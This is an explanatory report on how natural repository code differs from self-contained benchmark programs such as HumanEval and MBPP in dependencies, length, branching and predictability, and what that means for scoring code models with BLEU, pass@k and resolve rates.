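# Natural open-source code and self-contained benchmark programs: how they differ and what this means for evaluating code models

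## The two kinds of program and how code models are scored on them

Researchers test code models on two main kinds of program, natural open-source code and self-contained benchmark programs. Code models are machine-learning models that write, complete or represent program text. Natural code is what people wrote for use in a software project. A self-contained program runs, and makes sense to a reader, without any other project code. It is a benchmark puzzle if its author wrote it for a test, a contest or an exercise, with a known way to check answers. Puzzles are convenient to score, but most professional programming happens inside projects, so the value of a puzzle score depends on how much the two kinds of code have in common.

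Programmers divide code into functions, which are named pieces of a program that take inputs and return a result. A function's first line, the signature, gives its name and inputs, and many functions have a short description just below it, called the docstring. A class groups data with the functions that work on them, called methods. Programmers keep a project's files and the history of changes to them in a repository, and the website GitHub hosts tens of millions of public repositories. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a chosen input and checks the result.

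*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) defines program synthesis as the task of generating a program that satisfies given specifications. A specification states what the program must do, and for decades it was usually a logical formula or a set of examples. For a sorting program, the formula would state that every input list has an output list with the same items in sorted order. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) describes how a system can extract a program from a proof of such a formula. The program is then correct by construction, but writing the formula can be as hard as writing the code. Examples are easier to supply but rarely determine what the program should do in every case. Large language models made it practical to specify a program in a sentence or two of ordinary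 English, perhaps with a couple of examples.

### One program of each kind

The following function is an invented illustration of a benchmark puzzle.

```python
def longest_run(text):
    """Return the length of the longest run of one repeated character.

    >>> longest_run("aabbbc")
    3
    """
    best = current = 0
    previous = None
    for char in text:
        current = current + 1 if char == previous else 1
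        best = max(best, current)
        previous = char
    return best
```

A reader can understand the function without looking anywhere else. The docstring specifies its behaviour, and the example confirms it. A unit test takes one line, `assert longest_run("aabbbc") == 3`, which anyone with Python installed can run.

The second invented illustration is a method from an imaginary repository, a program that manages loans for a public library.

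```python
# lending/loans.py
from lending.opening_hours import count_open_days
from lending.config import settings

class Loan:
    # ... other methods, including the one that sets due_date ...

    def days_overdue(self, today):
        """Return how many days this loan is overdue."""
        days = count_open_days(self.due_date, today)
        return max(0, days - settings.GRACE_DAYS)
```

This method is shorter than the puzzle and has no loop, but nobody can run or fully understand it without other code from its project. It calls a helper, `count_open_days`, from another file, and reads a project setting, `GRACE_DAYS`, and a due date that other code in the class has stored. Each of these is a dependency, meaning a use, inside a function, of something defined elsewhere in the same repository. The docstring also doesn't fully specify what the method should do. A programmer who had only that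 one line would probably subtract one date from the other, which is a sensible reading but wrong for this library, where closed days do not count and borrowers get a few days of grace.

### Three families of benchmark

Benchmarks for code models used both kinds of program well before today's models existed. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) sorted the benchmarks they knew into three families in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*.

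In the oldest family, closed-domain benchmarks, the system must write a program in a small, single-purpose language from a logical formula or some input-output examples. The best-known is the SyGuS competition, whose tasks include transforming strings and manipulating rows of bits. A small language makes the problem tractable because there are fewer possible programs to search, but people do not build general software in such languages.

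Researchers collect natural code from open-source projects, usually on GitHub. They use it to test models on everyday programming tasks, such as completing a line, finding duplicated code, searching a code base, suggesting a readable name for a function, and writing a function from its docstring.

The last family comes from online programming contests such as Codeforces, TopCoder and AtCoder. It includes NAPS, a set of programs paired with pseudocode, and APPS, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. APPS has 10,000 problems, from one-line exercises to olympiad questions. The problem statements average 293 words, and problems in the test half average about 21 test cases each.

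Austin and colleagues built something different from these three. They wanted to test models in the general-purpose languages that people use to develop software, which ruled out the closed domains. They considered repository benchmarks useful for judging how well machine learning supports a wide range of engineering tasks, but they had a narrower question, which was whether a model can learn to write "small, self-contained programs from a description of the task". Contest problems come closer to testing this, but they often wrap the task in a story that hides the algorithm, so a model that could have written the code may fail because it missed the trick. Austin and colleagues suspected that this was why models had done so poorly on contest problems, and they asked for plain descriptions instead.

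Austin and colleagues chose small programs to isolate one ability, not because they had found that such programs resemble professional software. They list as limitations that their benchmark programs are short and simple, and that the ones their model solved were the shortest and simplest of the set. They hoped the benchmark would be a step toward larger programs with more complex specifications.

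### HumanEval and MBPP

Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) is a benchmark of 974 Python problems. Google recruited crowd workers with basic knowledge of Python to write each problem as a short statement, one function that solves it, and three test cases. The function had to run by itself and print nothing. Solutions average 6.8 lines, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 50, and most descriptions are a single sentence. In a sample of 100 problems, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists (a problem could have more than one label). The model is given the description and the three tests.

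Even for programs this small, some specifications were flawed. Some descriptions were ambiguous, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle, and some tests required behaviour that was missing from the description. The Google team checked and edited a subset by hand, which left 426 verified problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 63% before editing and 79% after. The model had not changed, so most of the 16-point gain presumably came from clearer wording and corrected tests, though results also changed on some unedited problems.

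Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced HumanEval in the same year, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote 164 Python problems by hand, each with a signature, a docstring, a solution and unit tests (7.7 on average), and they compare some of the problems to simple software interview questions. They wrote new problems because their model, Codex, had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already contained solutions to published contest problems. The model receives the signature and docstring and writes the body. Generation stops as soon as the model starts another function or class, which works only because the whole answer is one function.

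The problems vary widely in difficulty. In a single attempt, Codex had a 90% chance of writing correct code to add one to every number in a list, but only a 0.5% chance of writing a correct decoder for a scheme that scrambles text in groups of three characters. With one attempt each, Codex solved 28.8% of all the problems, while GPT-3, a general language model not specially trained on code, solved none.

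Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *simple evals* results table, to which the company stopped adding new models in July 2025, lists o4-mini at its high setting with 99.3% on HumanEval. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, Kadam (2026) considers both HumanEval and MBPP saturated, and sees even the versions with extra tests as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

### Likeness to a reference text

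A benchmark also needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. For repository code, researchers long did this usually by comparing text. The researcher hides a piece of code that a programmer wrote, asks the model to produce it, and measures how closely the model's answer matches the original. Exact match accepts only identical text. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, gives partial credit based on how many short runs of consecutive words or symbols in the model's answer also occur in the original, and it penalises answers that are too short.

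Comparing a model's output with a reference text is attractive because no code has to run. Every repository supplies many reference texts, and missing helpers or settings don't affect the comparison. CONCODE, a set of 104,000 exercises in writing Java code from docstrings, has no test cases, and its creators used BLEU for scoring. Its docstrings average 14.7 words, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that they often leave the task underspecified. Scoring against a reference text hides that problem because the reference is simply taken to be what the programmer meant.

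The trouble is that one behaviour has many texts. The body of `longest_run` could be a single line:

```python
return max((len(list(g)) for _, g in itertools.groupby(text)), default=0)
```

With `itertools` imported, this line returns the same result as the original for every string but shares almost no text with it. Changing `else 1` to `else 0` in the original alters only one character, so BLEU stays close to its maximum, but the function then returns 2 for `"aabbbc"` instead of the correct 3.

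Three teams found in 2021 that BLEU is a poor guide in practice to whether a program works. Austin and colleagues saw little correlation between the BLEU score of their model's programs and the share that worked. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect Codex answers to the same HumanEval problems, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The most damaging result came from APPS, on which Hendrycks and colleagues compared a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion. GPT-Neo passed more test cases at every level of difficulty, but GPT-2 had higher BLEU scores on the interview-level problems and on the competition problems, where it scored 30.2 to GPT-Neo's 29.3. BLEU scores also rose as the problems got harder, while the share of correct answers fell.

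All three comparisons used self-contained problems, which had tests that could expose BLEU's errors, so they do not measure how badly BLEU misleads on natural code. But BLEU misleads because programs with different text can behave identically, which is true of any kind of program.

### Functional correctness

The alternative is to measure functional correctness by running the program against tests, regardless of how it looks. Chen and colleagues support this approach by pointing to how programmers work. Some teams write the tests before the code, and most projects accept new code only after it passes its unit tests. This argument applies most directly to code inside projects, but Chen and colleagues tested standalone functions, which have no dependencies, largely for practical reasons. To test `longest_run`, a researcher needs only Python and a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty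 or malicious program can do no harm. To test `days_overdue`, the researcher also needs to install and configure the rest of the lending project and have a loan to call the method on. In either case, a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong.

A language model draws its answers partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result swings a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute

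$$
\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]
$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs out of the n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. Their ratio is the chance that k programs chosen at random all fail, so one minus that ratio is the chance that at least one succeeds. The symbol in front means an average over all problems in the benchmark.

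Suppose a model writes 10 programs for `longest_run` and 3 of them pass. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The estimate of pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the share of programs that passed. If all 10 programs fail on a second problem, that problem contributes 0, and a benchmark of these two problems would have a pass@5 of about 0.46.

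Chen and colleagues show that the formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which uses the observed success rate of 0.3 and gives 0.83, is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because it treats the five programs as if the same failure could turn up twice.

Scores depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The largest MBPP model solved about 60% of problems if any of 80 samples counted, although only 15 to 17% of its individual samples were correct. A high pass@100 is relevant to someone who can try a hundred programs and has tests to pick out the good one, but a programmer who accepts a suggestion in an editor usually has no such tests. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a variant trained further on standalone functions. It solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the tests were used to select from 100 samples, and 44.5% when the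 sample with the highest average probability under the model was selected instead.

Recent papers mostly report pass@1, and some, such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), compute it from a single deterministic answer per problem. According to Kadam, benchmarks of single functions still use pass@k, while benchmarks built on whole repositories report a resolve rate. For these, the model submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's files. The task counts as resolved if the tests that failed before the patch now pass and the tests of existing behaviour still pass.

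## Dependence, length and complexity: how natural code is built

When people call natural code "harder" or "more realistic" than benchmark puzzles, they may mean that it depends more on other code, is longer, branches more, or solves problems that take more ingenuity. These properties vary separately. The `days_overdue` method from the imaginary lending project is short and simple but depends on code in other files. The solution to a contest problem can use no outside code and still be long, full of branches and very hard to devise. Measurements of real projects show that natural code does depend heavily on other code, but that the typical method is short and branches little.

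### Four properties worked out for two programs

A function's dependence is how many dependencies it has and where they are defined. `longest_run` has no dependencies, because it calls only `max`, which is part of Python. `days_overdue` has three, one defined in its own class and two in other files.

Researchers usually measure length in lines of code, leaving out blank lines and comments. With docstrings left out too, `longest_run` has 8 lines and `days_overdue` has 3, including their signatures.

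Control-flow complexity concerns the routes that execution can take through a function. The standard measure is McCabe's cyclomatic complexity:

$$
M = 1 + p
$$

Here p is the number of predicates, the points where the program chooses between two ways forward, such as an `if` or the test that decides whether a loop runs again. Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java*, describe the result as the number of independent paths through the code, and note that it often serves as a sign of how hard a function is to test. The same number comes from drawing the function as a graph, with a node for each block of code and an edge for each possible step from one block to the next. With E edges and N nodes,

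$$
M = E - N + 2
$$

`longest_run` has two predicates, the loop and the choice between `current + 1` and `1`, so its complexity is 3. Its graph has eight edges and seven nodes (the set-up, the loop test, the comparison, the two possible values of `current`, the updates that follow, and the return). This also gives a complexity of 8 − 7 + 2 = 3. `days_overdue` has no predicates, so its complexity is 1, the lowest possible.

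Cyclomatic complexity counts the branches written in a function, which can differ from the decisions the program makes. Both examples call `max`, which has to compare two numbers. If a programmer replaced `max(best, current)` with an `if` statement, the complexity of `longest_run` would rise to 4, but its behaviour would stay the same. Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that a predicate that tests several variables counts no more than one that tests a single variable.

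Algorithmic difficulty is how hard it is to find a procedure that solves a problem once the problem is clear. It has no accepted formula, so researchers use proxies such as a contest's difficulty rating or the share of attempts that fail. `longest_run` needs one small idea, keeping a running count and resetting it whenever the character changes. `days_overdue` needs just a subtraction and is hard to write only for someone who doesn't know the project.

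| Property | `longest_run` | `days_overdue` |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 0 | 3 |
| Lines of code | 8 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 1 |
| Algorithmic difficulty | Low | Almost none |

### Most functions depend on their project

In *DevEval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million functions from 500 Python projects. They took the 50 projects with the most GitHub stars in each of ten popular topics on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Of the functions, 73.8% were non-standalone, meaning that they had at least one dependency, and these had 3.22 dependencies on average. `days_overdue`, with three dependencies, is close to that average. About two in five dependencies were on code in the same class, and the rest were split almost evenly between code elsewhere in the same file and code in other files. A code model that receives only the file it is working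 on would therefore lack the definitions for roughly 30% of the dependencies.

HumanEval and MBPP, by contrast, have no dependencies. *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a second benchmark from the same group, also reports the figure of about 74%, rounded to 73%, but the figure comes from the same 500 projects, so it adds no independent support. In a separate count, *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 70% of functions were non-standalone in the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub.

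Yu and colleagues also sorted functions into six levels by each function's most distant dependency. A function may also use anything from the levels above its own in this table.

| Level | What the function needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Only what is built into the language | `longest_run` |
| Slib-runnable | The standard library, which comes with the language | The one-line version of `longest_run` that uses `itertools` |
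| Plib-runnable | A public library that someone has to install | A function that downloads a page with `requests` |
| Class-runnable | Other code in the same class | A method that only reads `self.due_date` |
| File-runnable | Code outside the class but in the same file | A method that calls a helper at the top of its file |
| Project-runnable | Code in another file of the project | `days_overdue` |

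*The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) classifies existing benchmarks by these levels, placing MBPP at the self-contained level, HumanEval at the standard-library level, and three library-specific benchmarks at the public-library level.

### A function that uses only a public library

The levels make it easier to see where researchers disagree about what "standalone" means. The invented function below uses `requests`, a public library for fetching web pages, and nothing from its own project.

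```python
def fetch_title(url):
    """Return the title field of the JSON record at url."""
    return requests.get(url, timeout=10).json()["title"]
```

Yu and colleagues class `fetch_title` as non-standalone, because they allow a standalone function to use only built-in functions and the standard library. In the January 2024 version of DevEval, by Li and colleagues, `fetch_title` fits neither of the two classes. A standalone function "solely uses built-in elements", which would exclude `fetch_title`, but a dependency must be defined in the project, so `fetch_title` has none. The May 2024 version changed the wording to "built-in or public libraries", which makes `fetch_title` standalone, and EvoCodeBench uses the same phrase.

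The change seems to have affected only the wording. The January version already listed PandasEval and NumpyEval as 100% standalone, although their tasks are about public libraries (pandas and NumPy). It also counted 146 non-standalone functions among CoderEval's 230 Python problems. The pass rates that Yu and colleagues report for each level imply 167 under their own definition, and the 21 extra functions are those at the public-library level. DevEval and EvoCodeBench therefore agree in practice, and CoderEval differs from both.

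CoderEval's "more than 70%" includes functions like `fetch_title`, while DevEval's 73.8% excludes them, so the share in the 500 projects would be higher under CoderEval's definition. Which definition is better depends on what an evaluator wants to measure. Anyone can run `fetch_title` after installing one package, and thousands of public programs show how to use `requests`. A helper such as `count_open_days` exists in only one project, and a model has to find it there. This report therefore calls a function "standalone" if it has no dependencies on its project, even if it uses public libraries.

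### Dependence and the size of the project

All of these counts come from popular projects, which tend to be large. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for much smaller ones. It collects 61 Python repositories created after December 2024 and groups them by size.

| Lines of code in the repository | Repositories | Standalone functions and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 14 | 70.6% |
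| 500 to 1,000 | 17 | 36.9% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 | 45.2% |
| 2,000 or more | 10 | 26.2% |

RealBench's overall standalone share is 44.7%, much higher than DevEval's 26.2%. However, 44.7% is the plain average of the four percentages in the table, so the smallest repositories have as much weight as the largest, which contain far more functions. Weighting each group by its number of functions and methods gives about 38%. The smallest repositories are more like puzzles than like large projects.

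The standalone share doesn't fall steadily; it is higher in the third group than in the second. The largest repositories in RealBench have almost the same share as DevEval, but they average only 2,363 lines, against about 46,000 for the projects DevEval draws on. The share may level off once a project has a few thousand lines, or the match may be a coincidence, but ten repositories are too few to tell.

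Methods in larger projects do not seem to make more calls. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) reports about 5.1 method calls per method, almost regardless of project size. That count includes calls to libraries as well as to project code, so methods in larger projects could still depend more on project code. A larger repository already contains more of what a programmer needs, so a larger share of the calls can be to code within the project.

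### Is natural code longer?

Natural code is often said to be longer than benchmark code, and this is true of files. The solution to a puzzle usually fits in a file by itself, and RealBench's comparison of benchmarks lists an average of 21.4 lines for APPS and 59.8 for CodeContests, another collection of contest problems. The projects behind DevEval average 238 files and 46,313 lines, or nearly 200 lines per file. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (2018) reports that in the median project 37% of the code is in files of more than 750 lines, with a range from 10% for Java to 70% for JavaScript.

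The evidence on classes is thinner. Most puzzles contain no class, so any natural class is longer than what they require. ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 hand-written classes, is a fairer comparison, and its classes average 45.7 lines and about four methods. The repositories in RealBench average about three methods per class, so a natural class does not necessarily have more methods than a benchmark class, though each method may have far more connections to the rest of the project.

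The statement is doubtful for single functions, which most benchmarks ask a model to write. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the reference solutions of four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems, and BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks require public libraries. Yu and colleagues measured functions from repositories, and *ComplexCodeEval* (2024) gives figures for a benchmark of repository functions chosen for their complexity.

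| Functions | Average lines | Average cyclomatic complexity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (378 problems) | 6.7 | 2.6 | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| HumanEval | 6.3 | 3.3 | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 3.6 | Yu and colleagues |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 15.9 | 4.7 | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.5 | 9.0 | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| CONCODE, from Java repositories | 4.8 | 1.4 | Yu and colleagues |
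| CoderEval, from Java repositories | 10.2 | 3.1 | Yu and colleagues |
| CoderEval, from Python repositories | 32.0 | 4.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| ComplexCodeEval, from Python repositories | 38.2 | 7.6 | *ComplexCodeEval* |

Small differences in this table mean little, because researchers count lines in different ways. RealBench gives a third figure for HumanEval, 11.5 lines, although all three figures describe the same 164 solutions. Some of the gap between CoderEval's Python and Java functions may also come from counting, since a Python docstring sits inside the function and a Java documentation comment sits above it.

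Even so, repository functions vary widely in length, from under 5 lines in CONCODE to more than 38 in ComplexCodeEval. Much of this variation comes from how the functions were selected. CONCODE collected its methods automatically from about 33,000 repositories. For CoderEval, experienced engineers picked functions by hand, following rules that required, among other things, more than three lines of implementation. `days_overdue`, which has two, would not have qualified. CoderEval's Python functions are about four times as long as HumanEval's, but because they were selected partly for length, this ratio may not hold for natural functions in general.

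### How long ordinary methods are

Studies that count every method in a project, rather than selecting interesting ones, show that most methods are short. In the largest recent count, *What extraction cannot slim, and whether function injection can*, Sagenschneider (2026) scanned 580 open-source Java repositories as they stood before December 2020. This was six months before the preview of GitHub Copilot, so none of the code was written with today's coding assistants. Excluding test code, he found 3,026,902 methods, of which only 5.6% had 26 or more lines of code. The average LiveCodeBench solution is longer than at least 94% of these methods.

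Java has many getters and setters, which are trivial methods that only read or set one value. These pull the figures down, but other methods can be short too. *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (2022) reports on 677 methods at one company, Handora, excluding getters, setters, tests and some other routine methods. They averaged 6.8 lines with a median of 4, compared with an average of 6.8 and a median of 5 in MBPP. This shows that professional methods can be as short as crowd workers' exercises, but it is weak evidence for a general claim because Handora's developers were deliberately keeping their code under a complexity limit.

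Counting lines instead of methods gives a different result, because a few long methods contain a lot of code. Chowdhury and colleagues studied 785,606 Java methods from 49 open-source projects. After removing getters and setters and giving each project equal weight, they found that 30% of the code was in methods longer than 24 lines, 20% in methods longer than 36, and 10% in methods longer than 63. Sagenschneider's count suggests that only around one method in eighteen is longer than 24 lines. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* similarly reports that in the median Java project, 10% of the code is in methods of more than 75 lines. Across all the languages it covers, the median is 18%.

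A benchmark that samples methods at random will therefore contain mostly short ones, while one that samples lines at random and takes the method around each line will contain many more long ones. The first sample is representative of a project's methods, and the second of its code. Sampling by line probably better reflects how programmers spend their time, since long methods take longer to write and, as Chowdhury and colleagues found, need more changes later.

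These distributions describe Java, while HumanEval and MBPP are in Python. Shape of Code's *How are C functions different from Java methods?* (2020), a blog post with plots of 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions, concludes that most C code is in functions of 5 to 25 lines and most Java code is in one-line methods. The Java claim is hard to reconcile with the figures from Chowdhury and colleagues, even allowing for getters and setters, and may refer to the most common method length rather than to a majority of the code. Still, the difference between C and Java is a reason to be cautious about applying Java figures to Python.

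### Short methods and many dependencies go together

Natural methods are often short because programmers split long ones, and splitting creates dependencies. Suppose the lending project had no `count_open_days` helper and its library closed only on Sundays. A programmer could then have written the whole calculation in one place:

```python
def days_overdue(self, today):
    day = self.due_date
    days = 0
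    while day < today:
        day += timedelta(days=1)
        if day.weekday() != 6:  # closed on Sundays
            days += 1
    return max(0, days - settings.GRACE_DAYS)
```

This version has 8 lines and a complexity of 3, like `longest_run`. Moving the loop into a helper brings the method back down to 3 lines and a complexity of 1, but raises its dependencies from two to three. Other methods can then use the loop too. A benchmark that asks a model to write only the shorter `days_overdue` tests whether the model uses the existing helper, not whether it could have written the loop.

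Programmers call this kind of split Extract Method, and Chowdhury and colleagues looked for evidence that it reduces maintenance work. They had no project that existed in two versions, one with long methods and one with the same code in pieces, so they searched for small methods that only one other small method calls, and treated each such group as a long method that somebody had already split. They then compared these groups with single methods of the same total length, using four measures of how much the code had changed and one of how many bug fixes it had needed. In 84 of 115 comparisons across 23 projects, the small methods together had needed less work than the long one. Most of the differences were very small. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend keeping methods to 24 lines, but acknowledge that splitting makes a project's parts more dependent on each other.

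Some long methods are hard to split. Sagenschneider used a tool that searches for ways to cut a method into pieces of at most 25 lines, each with one exit, one result and no more than five inputs. It found no way to do this for 22.9% of the long methods. Early returns were a frequent obstacle. An early return ends a method partway through, but if it is moved into a helper, it ends only the helper. Neither the tool nor a second technique he tested worked on about 9,300 methods, a third of which were long simply because they contained tables of data.

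Natural code also seems to make more function calls. Sharifloo and colleagues counted an average of 2.1 calls in MBPP solutions and 3.1 in HumanEval solutions, compared with the 5.1 per method in Java projects. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but it fits the idea that a natural method does much of its work by calling other code, while a benchmark solution has to implement that work itself.

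### Branching and difficulty

Natural functions also branch less than people tend to assume. CONCODE's methods have an average complexity of 1.43, or 0.43 predicates per method. Every method that branches has at least one predicate, so at least 57% of the methods must have no branches. HumanEval solutions average between two and three predicates, and LiveCodeBench solutions average eight. Of the repository functions in the table above, only those in ComplexCodeEval come close to the contest solutions.

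*How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* cites earlier work that found no correlation between the size of a Java project and the cyclomatic complexity of its methods. Large projects do have more methods and more connections between them.

Length and complexity are related, since a longer method has more room for branches, and some researchers have argued that measuring both is redundant. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2016) tested this on 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*. They found only a moderate linear correlation, because complexity varies more among longer methods. Some long methods hardly branch at all, like the tables of data that Sagenschneider found.

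Neither length nor complexity measures algorithmic difficulty, and a clever algorithm may need only a few lines. Sagenschneider wrote a 32-line method called `describe` as an illustration for his paper. It checks an order for problems one after another and returns a message for the first it finds, such as "no order" or "inactive customer". It has eight `if` statements, so its complexity is 9. Its length and complexity are nearly the same as those of the average LiveCodeBench solution, yet any beginner who knew the list of checks could write it.

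Yu and colleagues noticed the same thing when they compared CoderEval with HumanEval. They describe HumanEval's functions as more algorithmic, and CoderEval's standalone functions as simpler and more practical, such as converting an integer to a string. They use this difference to explain why two small models scored lower on HumanEval than on CoderEval. Their explanation is based on reading the problems, because no measure of algorithmic difficulty was available, but it goes against the assumption that code from real projects is harder in every respect.

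### How length and complexity affect code models

In an early experiment on problem length, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a piece of text, such as "convert the string to lowercase" or "remove every third character from the string", and chained them into longer docstrings. Each extra step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly 2 to 3. At that rate, a chain of five steps succeeds between 16 and 81 times less often than a single step.

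The problems had no dependencies, and no step was much harder than the others, so dependence and algorithmic difficulty can't explain the decline. The problems differed in how many instructions Codex had to carry out correctly in one program. Chen and colleagues considered the decline unlike the behavior of human programmers, who can handle a chain of any length if they can handle a chain of two. The result is specific to a model from 2021, and current models are far more reliable on short instructions of this kind.

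In a related study of newer models, Sharifloo and colleagues checked whether more models failed on problems with more complex solutions. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one attempt at each of 865 problems from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard. They measured the complexity of each problem's reference solution in six ways, including cyclomatic complexity, length and the number of function calls.

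On LiveCodeBench, the best single measure of the code explained up to 32% of the variation in failure rates, and the probability of such a pattern arising by chance was below one in a million. Sharifloo and colleagues found no significant relationship on HumanEval and MBPP. On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting (how deeply the code puts one structure inside another) each explained about 14 to 15% of the variation, but the results were not statistically significant.

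The lack of a pattern on HumanEval and MBPP is weak evidence that complexity makes no difference there. All six models solved 318 of the 378 MBPP problems and 113 of the 164 HumanEval problems, which leaves few failures to explain. The solutions are also so short that their complexity cannot vary much. BigCodeBench-Hard has the opposite problem, since all six models failed 76 of its 148 tasks. Many of these tasks combine a vague description with strict tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved network addresses, as programmers normally do, and failed because the test expected every address.

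The one HumanEval problem that all six models failed shows that failure can have little to do with complexity. The task is to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets are balanced, and their code returned "true" too early. Sharifloo and colleagues found that models also treated a task as a better-known one in 20 of the LiveCodeBench failures and 24 of the BigCodeBench-Hard failures.

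The correlation on LiveCodeBench is also hard to interpret, because harder contest problems usually need longer solutions with more branches. The models may have failed because the code was complex or because the algorithm was hard to find, and the reference solution alone does not show which. Testing models on long, branching but easy functions like `describe` would help to separate the two causes. None of the four benchmarks contains project code, so the study cannot measure the effect of dependence, the property in which natural code differs most from puzzles. CoderEval does allow that comparison, and all three models that Yu and colleagues tested on it did substantially better on standalone functions.

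## Conventional code: what predictability measures and what it hides

Programmers repeatedly write the same kinds of loop, and they reuse names and patterns within a project. A code model can learn these habits and use them to predict code it has never seen. A program's length and complexity depend only on the program, but its predictability also depends on what the model has seen before.

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) proposed what researchers now call the naturalness hypothesis. Programming languages allow endless variety, but the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, so statistical models can predict them. For example, most Java programmers could guess that `;i++){` comes after `for(i=0;i<10`. Naturalness in this sense means predictability, but natural code is defined by who wrote it and why, so natural code can have low naturalness.

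### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a name, a number, an operator or a punctuation mark. The simplest kind, the n-gram model, counts how often each token followed the previous n − 1 tokens in its training text. Cross-entropy measures how well a model M predicts a program s made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ:

$$
H_M(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_M(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})
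$$

Each term is the number of bits for one token. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 adds 0 bits. The sum divided by n is the average number of bits per token, which is lower for more predictable code.

The last line of `days_overdue`, the method from the imaginary lending project, has 11 tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

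| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `max` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `(` | about 1 | 0 |
| `0` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `,` | about 1 | 0 |
| `days` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `-` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `settings` | 1/64 | 6 |
| `.` | about 1 | 0 |
| `GRACE_DAYS` | 1/256 | 8 |
| `)` | about 1 | 0 |

The total is 22 bits over 11 tokens, so the cross-entropy is 2 bits per token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Here it is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. But the two tokens that refer to the project's settings account for 14 of the 22 bits.

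Hindle and colleagues trained n-gram models on nine tenths of each of ten Java projects and tested them on the remaining tenth, then did the same with English text. The cross-entropy of English fell to just under 8 bits per word with the longest sequences, while Java's fell below 2 bits in some cases. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual gap for n-gram models at 3 to 4 bits. Each bit of difference doubles the probability, so a typical Java token is 8 to 16 times more predictable than a typical English word.

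The gap extends beyond Java. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) found in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* that C, Ruby, Clojure and Haskell were also at least 2 bits per token more predictable than English, while German and Spanish were much closer to English. Predictability also varies between programming languages under current models. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects under 18 language models, and their revised version includes models from 2026. Of 14 languages, Shell had the highest perplexity under every model, and Java was among the lowest. Evaluators should therefore not treat differences in perplexity between languages as a measure of the model's skill alone.

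### Forced and chosen repetition

A Java programmer who writes `while` has to write an opening bracket next, so a correct prediction of the bracket reveals nothing about the programmer's habits. Hindle and colleagues worried that Java might be predictable only because its grammar is simple. For each of ten Java projects, they trained a model on that project and tested it on the other nine. All ten share the same grammar, so if grammar explained everything, each model should have predicted the other projects as well as its own. Every model did worse on the others. Each project evidently has regularities of its own, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap in predictability between Java and English comes from grammar.

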